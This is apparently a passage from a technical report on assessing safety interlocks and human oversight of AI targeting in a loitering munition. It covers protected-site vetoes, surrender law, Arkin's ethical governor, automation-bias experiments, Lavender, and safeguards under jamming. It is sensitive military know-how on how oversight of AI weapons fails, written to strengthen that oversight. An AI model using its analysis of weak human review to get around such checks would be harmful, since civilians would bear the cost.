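The software should be able to add a provisional entry, which blocks attacks until a person confirms or rejects it. The instruction already lets commands list unverified sites, so this would be a small change. But the software must not be able to edit existing entries. Moving a hospital's coordinates by 500 metres or changing its category code removes its protection as effectively as deleting the entry. Merging duplicates is also risky, because two similar records may describe two clinics. An assessor can check this by confirming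 that the software has permission to append records but not to overwrite them.

The same rule could apply in flight. The munition could accept new entries by radio, but accept removals only before launch, when a person can check who authorised them. An enemy who broke into the radio link could then block attacks but could not remove a hospital from the list.

### Whether the list gives the enemy somewhere to hide

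If an enemy learns that the munition never attacks within 85 metres of a clinic, it has an obvious reason to park a missile launcher beside one. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) asks the related question of why Iran put a school next to a military facility. Amnesty has urged Iran to move civilians away from such facilities where feasible.

A veto has a real drawback, which is that it gives the enemy a reason to shelter near protected places. Learned software that adds entries to the protected list could make this worse if the enemy discovers that painting a playground on a depot is enough to get it listed, so a person has to review provisional entries promptly. But the incentive to shelter near hospitals already exists wherever an attacker tries to avoid hitting them. A hard veto makes the protection more predictable for one type of weapon, though the commander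 may still have other types.

The 2015 instruction does not forbid attacks on lawful targets near protected sites, so a hard veto is stricter than the policy it enforces. This is usually tolerable for a loitering munition, because it can wait for the launcher to drive away, or the commander can have someone examine the site and decide whether to use another weapon. It is much less tolerable for troops who are under fire from the clinic and have only this munition to fire back with. An assessor should ask what else those troops will carry before accepting a veto that nobody in the field can lift.

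## Finding what no fixed rule can check about a lawful target

An attack can stay within its area and time limits, spare friendly forces and every listed hospital, and still be unlawful. The main written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but American forces work under similar rules. Several of these rules depend on what people are doing, what they intend, or what a commander expects to gain, which no instrument measures.

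### What makes a target lawful

The basic rule, distinction, requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must assume so.

To be a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a civilian truck usually meets it only if someone uses it, or plans to use it, for a military purpose.

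Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's three tests, the person's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to injure protected people or damage protected objects. It must also cause that harm directly and be designed to help one side at the other's expense. Travelling to and from the act counts as taking part. On this view, a farmer who drives out to plant a mine is a lawful target on the way there and on the way home, but not when he takes the same road to market the next morning.

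Lawyers dispute these tests. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. A programmer would have to take a side in this dispute before encoding the rule.

Combatants can gain protection too. Nobody may attack a person who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to fight, if the attacker recognises this or should. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

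Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. As precautions, the protocol also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

### One tank, several legal answers

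Suppose the example munition finds a tank standing beside a house, with a warm engine and its gun pointing backwards.

| What is happening | May the munition attack? |
|---|---|
| The crew are waiting in ambush | Yes, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive |
| The crew have fled, and the enemy could recover the tank | Usually yes, because it is still military equipment |
| The crew have fled, and several families are hiding in the house | Only if the advantage outweighs the expected harm to them |
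| The crew are inside and have made clear that they are surrendering | No |

The tank's position, speed, temperature and gun direction could be identical in all four cases.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force similarly dropped 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops, according to *Iraqis 'psyched out of the war'* (Cockburn, 1992). One leaflet told tank crews that to surrender they should raise the gun as high as it would go, swing it over the back deck, show the tank's side to the approaching forces and leave the hatches open.

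On 29 January, Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Ras al-Khafji with their turrets reversed, and turned their guns forward only when the fighting began. Some journalists suspected perfidy, the war crime of faking a protected status to attack. An American government report, reprinted in the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* (2005), rejected that view because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender. A reversed gun may or may not be part of an official surrender signal.

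A designer could program the rest of the leaflet's instructions and protect any crew who followed them exactly. But a crew with a jammed hatch, or one that never saw the leaflet, might climb out with their hands up, and the law would protect them too. Surrender signals can also be false. In another incident in that war, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag, and others hidden in nearby buildings then fired on the Saudi patrol that came to accept their surrender.

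The law is also vague about when a surrender takes effect. The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War*, acknowledges this gap, describing surrender as an offer by one side and an ability to accept it on the other, and treating the issue as one of reasonableness. An assessor should reject any argument from a vendor that nobody can surrender to a loitering munition because it cannot take prisoners. Accepting that argument would let designers remove a legal protection by building a weapon that cannot respond to a surrender.

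### Why better logic does not help

A deterministic interlock needs a condition that instruments can measure and a program can check. Let *m*(*s*) be the readings in a situation *s*, and *L*(*s*) the correct legal answer. The interlock applies some fixed rule *f* to the readings. Now take two situations with the same readings but different legal answers:

*m*(*s*₁) = *m*(*s*₂), but *L*(*s*₁) ≠ *L*(*s*₂).

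The rule must give the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, whatever *f* is. The ambush and the surrender in the table are such a pair. A more complex rule will not separate them, and proving the program correct would only prove that it gives the same output for both.

More sensors would separate some pairs. A camera may well record an open hatch or raised hands. But it produces only a grid of brightness values, and something has to interpret those values as hands. In scenes as varied as a battlefield, only learned perception or a person can do that.

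The military advantage of destroying a target may not be observable at the target. If a tank near an occupied house blocks the only road for an assault at dawn, destroying it might justify some risk to the families inside. If the commander cancelled the assault an hour ago, the same strike could be excessive, although nothing about the tank or the house has changed. A person therefore has to supply the weapon with the military value of the attack.

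Because no fixed rule can fully check whether a target is lawful, designers have two options. The interlock can check something narrower, such as position or time, or it can try to check lawfulness using the output of a learned component or a person's judgement. An interlock that uses a learned component depends on the kind of software it was meant to confine.

The argument is only that surrender cannot be judged in the part of the weapon that an engineer can inspect in full. Soldiers cannot observe intentions either and have only light and sound to go on, so they may judge surrender badly, and learned software might do it better.

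### Where a fixed rule can still work

For a simple target such as an incoming missile over open sea, a fixed rule can come very close to the legal answer. Radar can track the missile, it has no crew to surrender and no civilian use, and the advantage of stopping it is obvious. Over a city, falling debris may kill people on the ground, so somebody still has to assess proportionality. The rule also has to identify missiles correctly, which Patriot's rule failed to do when it classified a British Tornado jet as a missile.

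For other targets, designers can accept an interlock that refuses some lawful attacks. It could permit an attack only if the attack would be lawful in every situation that might produce the current readings. It would then never permit an unlawful attack. This is a good answer to the argument above, but readings that meet this condition are hard to find.

A silent tank never qualifies as a target, because its crew may be surrendering. A tank that has just fired is a better candidate, because its crew have committed a hostile act and simple sensors can detect the flash and blast of a large gun. A rule that allowed an attack only within ten seconds after the tank fired would exclude nearly all surrenders. A crew might give up during those ten seconds, but the Pentagon argued in its 1992 report that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment assumes certain risks.

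The shot does not show whose tank it is or who is in the house, so the commander would also have to confine the munition to areas with no civilians or friendly forces. If only one enemy tank in ten fires while the munition is overhead, the rule prevents nine in ten attacks that might have been lawful.

The third reply is that the commander has already judged lawfulness, so the weapon does not need to. The protocol gives the duty to verify a target to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. An artillery shell cannot detect a white flag, but that does not make it unlawful. On this view, the interlocks only have to keep the weapon to what the commander decided, and fixed limits on area and time can help.

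This works well when the commander has judged a particular object, not just a category, and little time passes before impact. Suppose that crews in a collapsing army surrender at random times, after ten hours on average. The chance that a given crew surrenders during a shell's one-minute flight is about 1 in 600, compared with about 1 in 20 during the half hour that the example munition may spend circling. Even if the commander's judgement was equally good in both cases, it is more likely to be out of date when the circling munition strikes.

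Time also weakens the duty to call off an attack. That duty applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not lawful, which cannot happen if nobody is watching.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a serious attempt to put the law into software. In 2009, with US Army funding, he and two colleagues built a prototype called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The prototype sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and checks every lethal action the controller proposes.

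The governor works from a list of constraints. Some are prohibitions, taken from the laws of war or from the mission's rules of engagement. Others are obligations, which are mission rules that require an attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Changing a constraint based on the laws of war takes special two-key permission. The logic for permitting an attack is

*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …),

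where *D* means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty, each *F* is a prohibition that applies, and each *O* is an obligation that applies. If the whole expression is false, the robot does not fire. The governor then looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the attack if it finds none that is acceptable.

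Much of this is good interlock design. The governor blocks by default, and an engineer can read every constraint. It is also stricter than most rules, because it refuses an attack that nothing forbids unless a mission rule requires it. But the design lets operators override the governor, so it is not a hard veto.

The developers described two simulated demonstrations. In the first, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

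The simulation gave the governor the facts that are hardest to establish, such as that the target was an identified enemy convoy. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate identification a major assumption of their research, though they believed it would eventually be possible. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner, but neither demonstration tested how the robot would recognise a surrender.

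The proportionality check relied on figures that people had entered beforehand. The developers rated the military necessity of each target from 1 to 5, and a table listed how much collateral damage each rating allowed. They described the table's values as purely hypothetical. In this design the program only looks up a number, so whoever fills in the table makes the legal judgement about whether killing the taxi's passengers would be excessive.

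The device therefore combines both options from the earlier argument. Its constraints on kill zones and hospitals check positions against a map, which is only part of checking lawfulness. The condition *D* covers most of the legal requirements for the target, and it comes from perception. If the example recogniser supplied *D*, the 2% of civilian trucks that it misclassifies as military would reach the governor already marked as identified enemy vehicles.

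Arkin defends the system by arguing that it only needs to do better than people. Teaching slides from Tufts University quote him as saying that he does not believe an unmanned system can be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". According to Routledge, which published his book, he argues in it that the first steps towards building robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach in the future. A frightened soldier may shoot at a doubtful figure in self-defence, whereas a robot can wait or move closer, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. This helps when somebody waves a white flag, because a munition that honours a false surrender loses one target, whereas the Saudi patrol risked their lives.

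That argument supports a cautious rule about when to hold fire, but it does not show that robots would make fewer mistakes overall. Simulations that assume correct identification cannot provide evidence either way.

Arkin told Weng in an interview that his group had mostly used first-order predicate logic, a standard formal language for stating rules, and that the logic did not have to be deep because the material was explicit in many cases. A ban on attacking hospitals is explicit, but the difficulty with the tank is establishing the facts to which the rule applies.

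It is unclear whether the governor ever influenced a weapon. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback".

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the broader criticism that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that signal human intentions. This may not hold for every future machine, because learned software keeps getting better at interpreting people. But an improved model would still be a learned component, and an assessor would understand its logic no better than before.

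### Compliance by design and legal reviews

The idea of building the law into a weapon returned in 2026 under the names "compliance by design" and "lawful by design". Its supporters usually mean something more modest than Arkin did. In *Compliance by Design II* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, Gerald Mako argues that software features can make a weapon easier for lawyers to review. He lists controls that let a person supervise and intervene, displays that explain the software's recommendations, runtime monitors, and records that reviewers can audit.

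Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons, and the United States has an equivalent process. Mako's features would help reviewers, who otherwise have little evidence of how learned software behaves. His examples come from the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, for which it requested nearly $1 billion in April 2026. In February, one of these aircraft flew for four hours while its software carried out a ground operator's high-level commands. In April, another test aircraft switched between three companies' software in flight.

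These tests are evidence that the software follows commands and that its interfaces work, but they have little bearing on whether it can recognise a surrender. Mako acknowledges that operators may trust the software too much, companies may keep their algorithms secret, jamming makes behaviour hard to validate, and frequent updates can leave the records out of date.

A more basic problem is that a weapon can behave predictably and still be unlawful. A munition that always attacks any tank with a reversed gun would be easy to explain and audit. The Lieber Institute article describes the standard for review as whether a system behaves predictably "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 instead requires the state to determine whether using the weapon would be *prohibited* in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with interlocks, the Article 36 test is more useful to an assessor because it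 calls for a list of situations in which nobody may use the weapon. For the example munition, a situation in which an army is taking thousands of prisoners would be high on that list.

Bruun and Goussac (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, are more sceptical. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, they name Arkin's governor as one possible meaning of "lawful by design". They accept that design choices matter, including the score at which software classifies something as a target, but argue that nobody can engineer compliance, because it also depends on who uses the system and in what circumstances. A munition with sound interlocks can still be involved in a violation if its crew send it somewhere its designers never planned for.

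Bruun and Goussac also warn governments against relying on suppliers for legal expertise. Humanitarian law is largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. That is weak evidence about what their staff know, since companies do not advertise everything they do. Even so, Bruun and Goussac sensibly recommend that states keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims, for instance through independent tests and contracts that require disclosure.

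If fixed rules cannot determine whether a target is lawful, the design has to include human judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch, a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 directive still contains that requirement, so an assessor should ask which document the programme follows.

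Realistic cases can make a legal review more demanding. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes a set of scenarios, published by the UN's disarmament research institute in July 2026, that examine autonomous weapons in specific combat situations. An assessor could write such cases in pairs that have the same instrument readings but different legal answers, and ask the developers which part of their design would distinguish the two cases. If they say a measurement would, they should be able to identify the sensor that takes it. If they say the recogniser would, the assessor should consider the case under the recogniser's error rate and give the interlocks no credit for it.

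For the ambush and the surrender, the developers of the example munition would probably say the operator can tell the difference. The assessor then has to find out what the operator can see.

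## Testing whether the operator's consent is independent

The operator's judgement can depend on the recogniser even though the example munition's fire button is electrically separate from it. An operator who relies on the recogniser's picture and label may add little more than a delay.

Many of the earlier sums assumed that the operator approves every nomination. Now let *q* be the share of wrong nominations that the operator approves. For any one civilian truck,

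P(attack) = *e* × *q*,

where *e* is the recogniser's error rate of 2%. An operator who rejects 90% of wrong nominations has a *q* of 0.1 and cuts the risk to 0.2%. One who sees the same misleading picture as the recogniser, and rejects only 30%, cuts it to 1.4%. The wiring is identical in both cases.

An assessor needs to know how often the operator refuses wrong nominations and how often they refuse correct ones, because a high overall refusal rate does not show good judgment. In the earlier search of ten square kilometres, a quarter of the nominations were wrong. An operator who refused 30% of all nominations at random would prevent some attacks on civilians, but a quarter of the remaining attacks would still be wrong.

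The assessor can apply four tests before counting the operator as a safeguard. The operator should have information that the recogniser did not supply, enough time to use it, and real freedom to refuse. The operator should also have a measured record of rejecting wrong nominations that testers have planted.

### Information, time and freedom to refuse

A second drone's view of the truck from another side, or a report from troops who can see it, might be useful. The munition's own uncropped video is less useful, because dust that hides the truck's markings from the recogniser also hides them from the operator. It still has some use, since a crop may leave out the people queuing behind the truck.

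An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes the usual worry that a commander who sees several plausible targets will give too much weight to the one software recommends. It warns that software can also exclude targets before the commander knows there is a choice, so the operator never gets to weigh them. To find such omissions, an assessor can use the method in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), which examines what people can observe, predict and direct in the software they work with. For the example tracker, the assessor would ask whether the operator can see which vehicle it is following, predict when it will lose that vehicle, and stop the tracker.

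The time available depends on the workload as well as the length of the dive. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. One reviewer working eight hours a day would have less than ten minutes for each. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that a high tempo can overwhelm people's capacity to verify targets independently. The assessor can measure how long operators take to reach a reliable answer without the recogniser's help and compare that with the time they will have in use, which was about a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

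It is easy to write a manual that lets operators refuse a system's recommendations. Mimran, a legal scholar quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes the Israeli targeting system Gospel as a tool for commanders "who may choose to disregard the recommendations". Whether commanders disregard them in practice depends partly on their superiors. If refusing takes a written explanation and approving takes one click, operators will probably refuse less often.

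Software can also get a wrong target approved by nominating it repeatedly. Suppose the operator rejects a wrong nomination with 90% probability, but the munition circles back and nominates the same truck ten times. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the operator approves it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A fixed rule should therefore make a refusal last until a person withdraws it. The rule needs a way to recognise the truck on the next pass, which is easy if the truck is parked but may require the learned tracker if it is moving.

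### What experiments have measured

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting advice one should follow. Most of the military evidence on both is recent.

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. A control condition offered no recommendation.

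Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. With two possible answers and random advice, the advice would have contradicted them about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more compliant. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most.

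Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

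Even 8.3% is not the *q* that an assessor needs, because it counts only cadets who switched to the wrong advice and leaves out those who had already given the same wrong answer. Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, about 23% would have agreed with wrong advice before seeing it, and another 8% would have switched to it. They would then have rejected about 69% of wrong nominations, which would cut the example recogniser's 2% to about 0.6%.

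Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible if such descriptions were reliable, but in the experiment the "well-tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. A vendor's assurance could likewise make operators trust the recogniser more without making it more accurate.

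An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found aversion to the targeting system instead. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

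That result is reassuring about rubber-stamping, but an operator can distrust software and still fail to spot its mistakes. The effect of the extra detail is harder to judge, because it made people more willing to accept the system's recommendations, which helps if the recommendations are right. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust.

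Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot an approaching person, using a mouse as the control for a remote gun. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of recognition software. The labels had no detectable effect on the decisions, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

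*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators trust what they can see. This limit supports the test on information, because the trainees could look for a rifle or a camera in the person's hands, whereas the munition's operator may see only a blurred truck and no sign of who is using it.

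Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied a different question by surveying more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. There still seems to be no published figure for how often serving officers reject wrong nominations from a fielded system.

### How far these tasks resemble targeting

The aircraft task resembles targeting in its short deadlines and poor images. But participants could find the correct answer by comparing wings and tails with a guide, and no such guide shows whether a civilian truck is carrying ammunition. The stakes were also low, since a cadet's mistake killed nobody and the reward for taking part was worth 0.1% of the course's points.

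Participants also gave their own answer before seeing any advice. A targeting screen that shows the recogniser's label first might influence operators more, because they would have no earlier answer to defend.

The most important difference may be how often the advice was wrong. In the aircraft experiments it was wrong half the time, so people who noticed this had good reason to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the earlier example of a well-chosen square kilometre, only about 3% of nominations were wrong. An operator could approve dozens of correct nominations before meeting a wrong one, and might have stopped looking closely by then. Improving the recogniser could therefore raise *q*. If a new version halved *e* but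 operators approved twice the share of its errors, civilians would be no safer.

### Lavender and the seconds of review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on Israel's use of an AI targeting tool in Gaza (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The tool, Lavender, rates people on how likely they are to be militants. *AI at War*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises the investigation, which +972 carried out with the news site Local Call. In the early weeks of the war, Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and people often approved targets in under 20 seconds despite a 10% error rate.

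If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Spending five minutes on each person would have taken 13 reviewers about a month. If the reported times are right, the speed of review was largely a staffing choice.

The Israeli army disputes the account. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the army's stated principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander could follow that principle and still decide in 20 seconds, so following it does not show that the review was independent.

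Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They instead attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, more time might have changed little, because a reviewer whose rules require accepting anyone above a certain score will give the same approval after an hour with the file. The public evidence does not settle the question, so an assessor should not treat 20 seconds as an established figure. The dispute does show that reviewers need both time and authority to disagree with the score.

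### USS Vincennes and the errors people add

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis system contradicted what the crew believed about the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues go further, stating that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

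Requiring an operator's consent would not have helped, because the people aboard made the mistake. For the example munition, the effect of such mistakes depends on whether the operator can attack a truck that the recogniser has not nominated. If so, the risk to a civilian truck is

*e* × *q* + (1 − *e*) × *h*,

where *h* is the chance that the operator picks out a civilian truck by mistake and attacks it. Suppose *q* is 10% and *h* is 0.5%. The total is then about 0.7%, compared with 0.2% if the operator can only approve or refuse nominations. A good reviewer could therefore more than triple the risk by also choosing targets.

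Designers can require both a nomination from the recogniser and the operator's consent for every attack. An operator's mistake can then let a wrong nomination through, but cannot start an attack by itself. However, troops cannot use the munition against a real target that the recogniser misses. If the programme also wants manual targeting, the assessor should treat it as a separate function with its own tests.

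### Approving an attack and having to stop one

American doctrine may be moving away from operator approval. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported (in a story carried by NDTV) that the Pentagon had approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April but had not released it, although it was unclassified. A new chapter on the future of targeting says that a human "in the loop" currently initiates actions. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

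The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

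A person who monitors an attack has to notice a mistake and object in time. Suppose an operator responds before the deadline 60% of the time and, when responding, rejects 90% of wrong nominations. If the attack needs approval, a wrong nomination leads to an attack only when the operator responds and approves it, which happens 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the time. If the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects, the operator stops only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of wrong nominations, and the other 46% lead to an attack.

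With the recogniser's 2% error rate, the risk to a civilian truck is 0.12% under approval and 0.92% under monitoring, which is nearly eight times as high even though the operator's judgement is the same.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that this kind of supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because of automation bias and short decision times. The calculation supports the concern about time without assuming any bias. The experiments are less helpful because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the aircraft task could measure only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act without a prompt. A monitoring design depends heavily on people acting without a prompt.

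Existing policy may also fail to catch a weak review before launch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A programme could therefore have the munition reviewed under the directive, but not the separate software that shapes what its operator sees. The assessor should examine both.

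### Making the operator's judgement more independent

A second sensor gives the operator the best chance of catching an error if it fails in different conditions from the first. A view from another angle may show that a supposed rocket tube is a drainpipe, but heavy dust could obscure both cameras' views. For fixed targets, some of the experts in the Bloomberg story suggested automatically checking public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. That would bring in outside information, but it would help little with mobile targets such as trucks.

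Designers can also delay the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement. Horowitz and Kahn used this order in their experiment but did not compare it with showing the advice first, so their results do not show how much it helps. If a munition displays only nominated trucks, the operator would know that every truck on the screen had been nominated, even with the label hidden. The display would therefore have to include trucks that the recogniser had not nominated, which takes more of the operator's time.

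A second reviewer could greatly reduce the risk if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If each independently rejects 90% of wrong nominations and either can refuse, only 1% get through, and the risk falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. But if one wrong nomination in ten is convincing enough to fool anyone who sees the picture, the second reviewer catches nothing extra and the risk stays at 0.2%. The second reviewer should therefore have different information and should not know what the first decided. In Horowitz and Kahn, people most often followed advice from a human analyst described as well tested, so a trusted colleague's approval could be as persuasive as the software's. Adding a second reviewer also blocks more correct attacks. If each independently refuses 10% of correct nominations, together they refuse 19%.

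Testers can plant wrong nominations among the real ones and count how many the operator approves. This does not make the operator's judgement independent, but it provides the measurement that the other remedies need. If an operator approves 10 out of 100 wrong nominations, a 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 5% to 18%, which puts the risk to a civilian truck between about 0.1% and 0.35%. Testers should also plant correct nominations, because otherwise an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score.

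The planted errors should come from the recogniser's real mistakes. Suppose operators reject 90% of wrong nominations in clear pictures and 30% in dusty ones. If testers plant errors in clear pictures but the recogniser errs mostly in dust, they will estimate the risk at 0.2% when it is close to 1.4%. Planting many errors may also make operators more alert, so the measured rejection rate may hold only while the planting continues.

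Approving a planted case must never release a weapon. The guide to unmanned systems recommends that each weapon respond only to messages carrying that weapon's identifier, so designers can give planted cases an identifier that no weapon accepts. The operator's screen must not show which cases are planted.

If a programme has no such record, the assessor can treat the operator like unanalysed software and set *q* at 1. The risk to the civilian truck is then the recogniser's full 2%.

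## Weighing what is lost under jamming and time pressure

Even a careful operator can help only while the radio link works and there is time to look. Armed forces want learned targeting most when an enemy is jamming the link or a missile is seconds away. Consent and outside checks are unavailable at those moments, so a sceptic can object that interlocks confine machine learning to situations where soldiers need it least.

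Time pressure takes people out of the decision but hardly affects a fixed rule, because a computer applies it in milliseconds. Jamming, by contrast, leaves the rule running but may cut off the information it needs.

### Twenty-eight seconds

Suppose a ship first detects a missile at 25 kilometres, approaching at 900 metres a second. It will arrive in

25,000 / 900 ≈ 28 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. If their interceptor averages 700 metres a second and has to meet the missile at least five kilometres out, they must launch it within about 15 seconds of detection. If the radar needs six seconds to establish a reliable track, about nine seconds remain. That is enough for the five-second human decision that ARI wants, but if two missiles arrived together, one operator considering them in turn would need ten seconds.

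The interlocks fit easily into the same nine seconds. An IFF challenge and reply take a tiny fraction of a second, and rules on speed or area just compare numbers. But the crew lose the chance to notice that a rule is wrong.

Navies deal with this by having the crew consent in advance, when they switch on an automatic mode and don't yet know what will fly into range. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships at close range, has such a mode, in which it can track and fire at an incoming object without anyone approving the shot. Aegis has automatic modes too.

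When the crew turn on an automatic mode, they approve a rule for engaging targets rather than a particular target, and the risk depends on how long the mode stays on. Suppose the mode would wrongly engage one in 10,000 of the friendly or civilian aircraft that come within range. If three pass during a ten-minute attack, the risk is three in 10,000. If the crew leave the mode on for a week and 2,000 pass, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 18%. A timer that switches the mode off unless somebody renews it would be a simple interlock. The crew also have to know which setting amounts to consent, which was the problem with Patriot's change to ready status in 2003.

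If a learned recogniser controlled such a mode, the captain would be consenting to criteria that nobody can read.

The targets that leave the least time are usually fast enough for a simple speed rule to help. With slow attack drones, the difficulty is their number. Russia launches dozens or hundreds of Shahed drones at once, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, and flying each interceptor by hand limits how many one pilot can manage. Software that steers the last part of the interception lets one operator handle several. If the operator still picks each target, 30 drones in ten minutes leave 20 seconds for each. That is tight, but it may be enough to recognize an object that looks like little else in the sky.

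### What jamming takes away

An interlock has to block an action when it lacks the information it needs, so jamming can make a munition both safer and less useful. The table assumes the example munition stores its limits on board and has its own clock.

| Protection | Radio link lost | Satellite position lost | Camera obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming locks in the fuze | Work | Work | Work |
| Time limit | Works | Works | Works |
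| Area limit and veto for protected places | Work with boundaries loaded before launch | Block, unless another position source is good enough | Work |
| Veto based on friendly positions | Positions go out of date within minutes | Blocks | Works |
| Cap on attacks by a whole group | Fails, because the munitions cannot share a count | Works | Works |
| Operator's consent to a new target | Unavailable | Available | Available, but from a poor picture |
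| Operator's abort | Unavailable | Available | Available |

Losing satellite position can quickly make a safe area limit unusable. A munition can still estimate where it is from its speed, heading and flying time, but if the wind differs from the forecast by five metres a second, the estimate drifts by five metres every second. The limit's boundary has to move inward at the same rate. A square one kilometre across would keep a quarter of its area after 50 seconds and none after 100.

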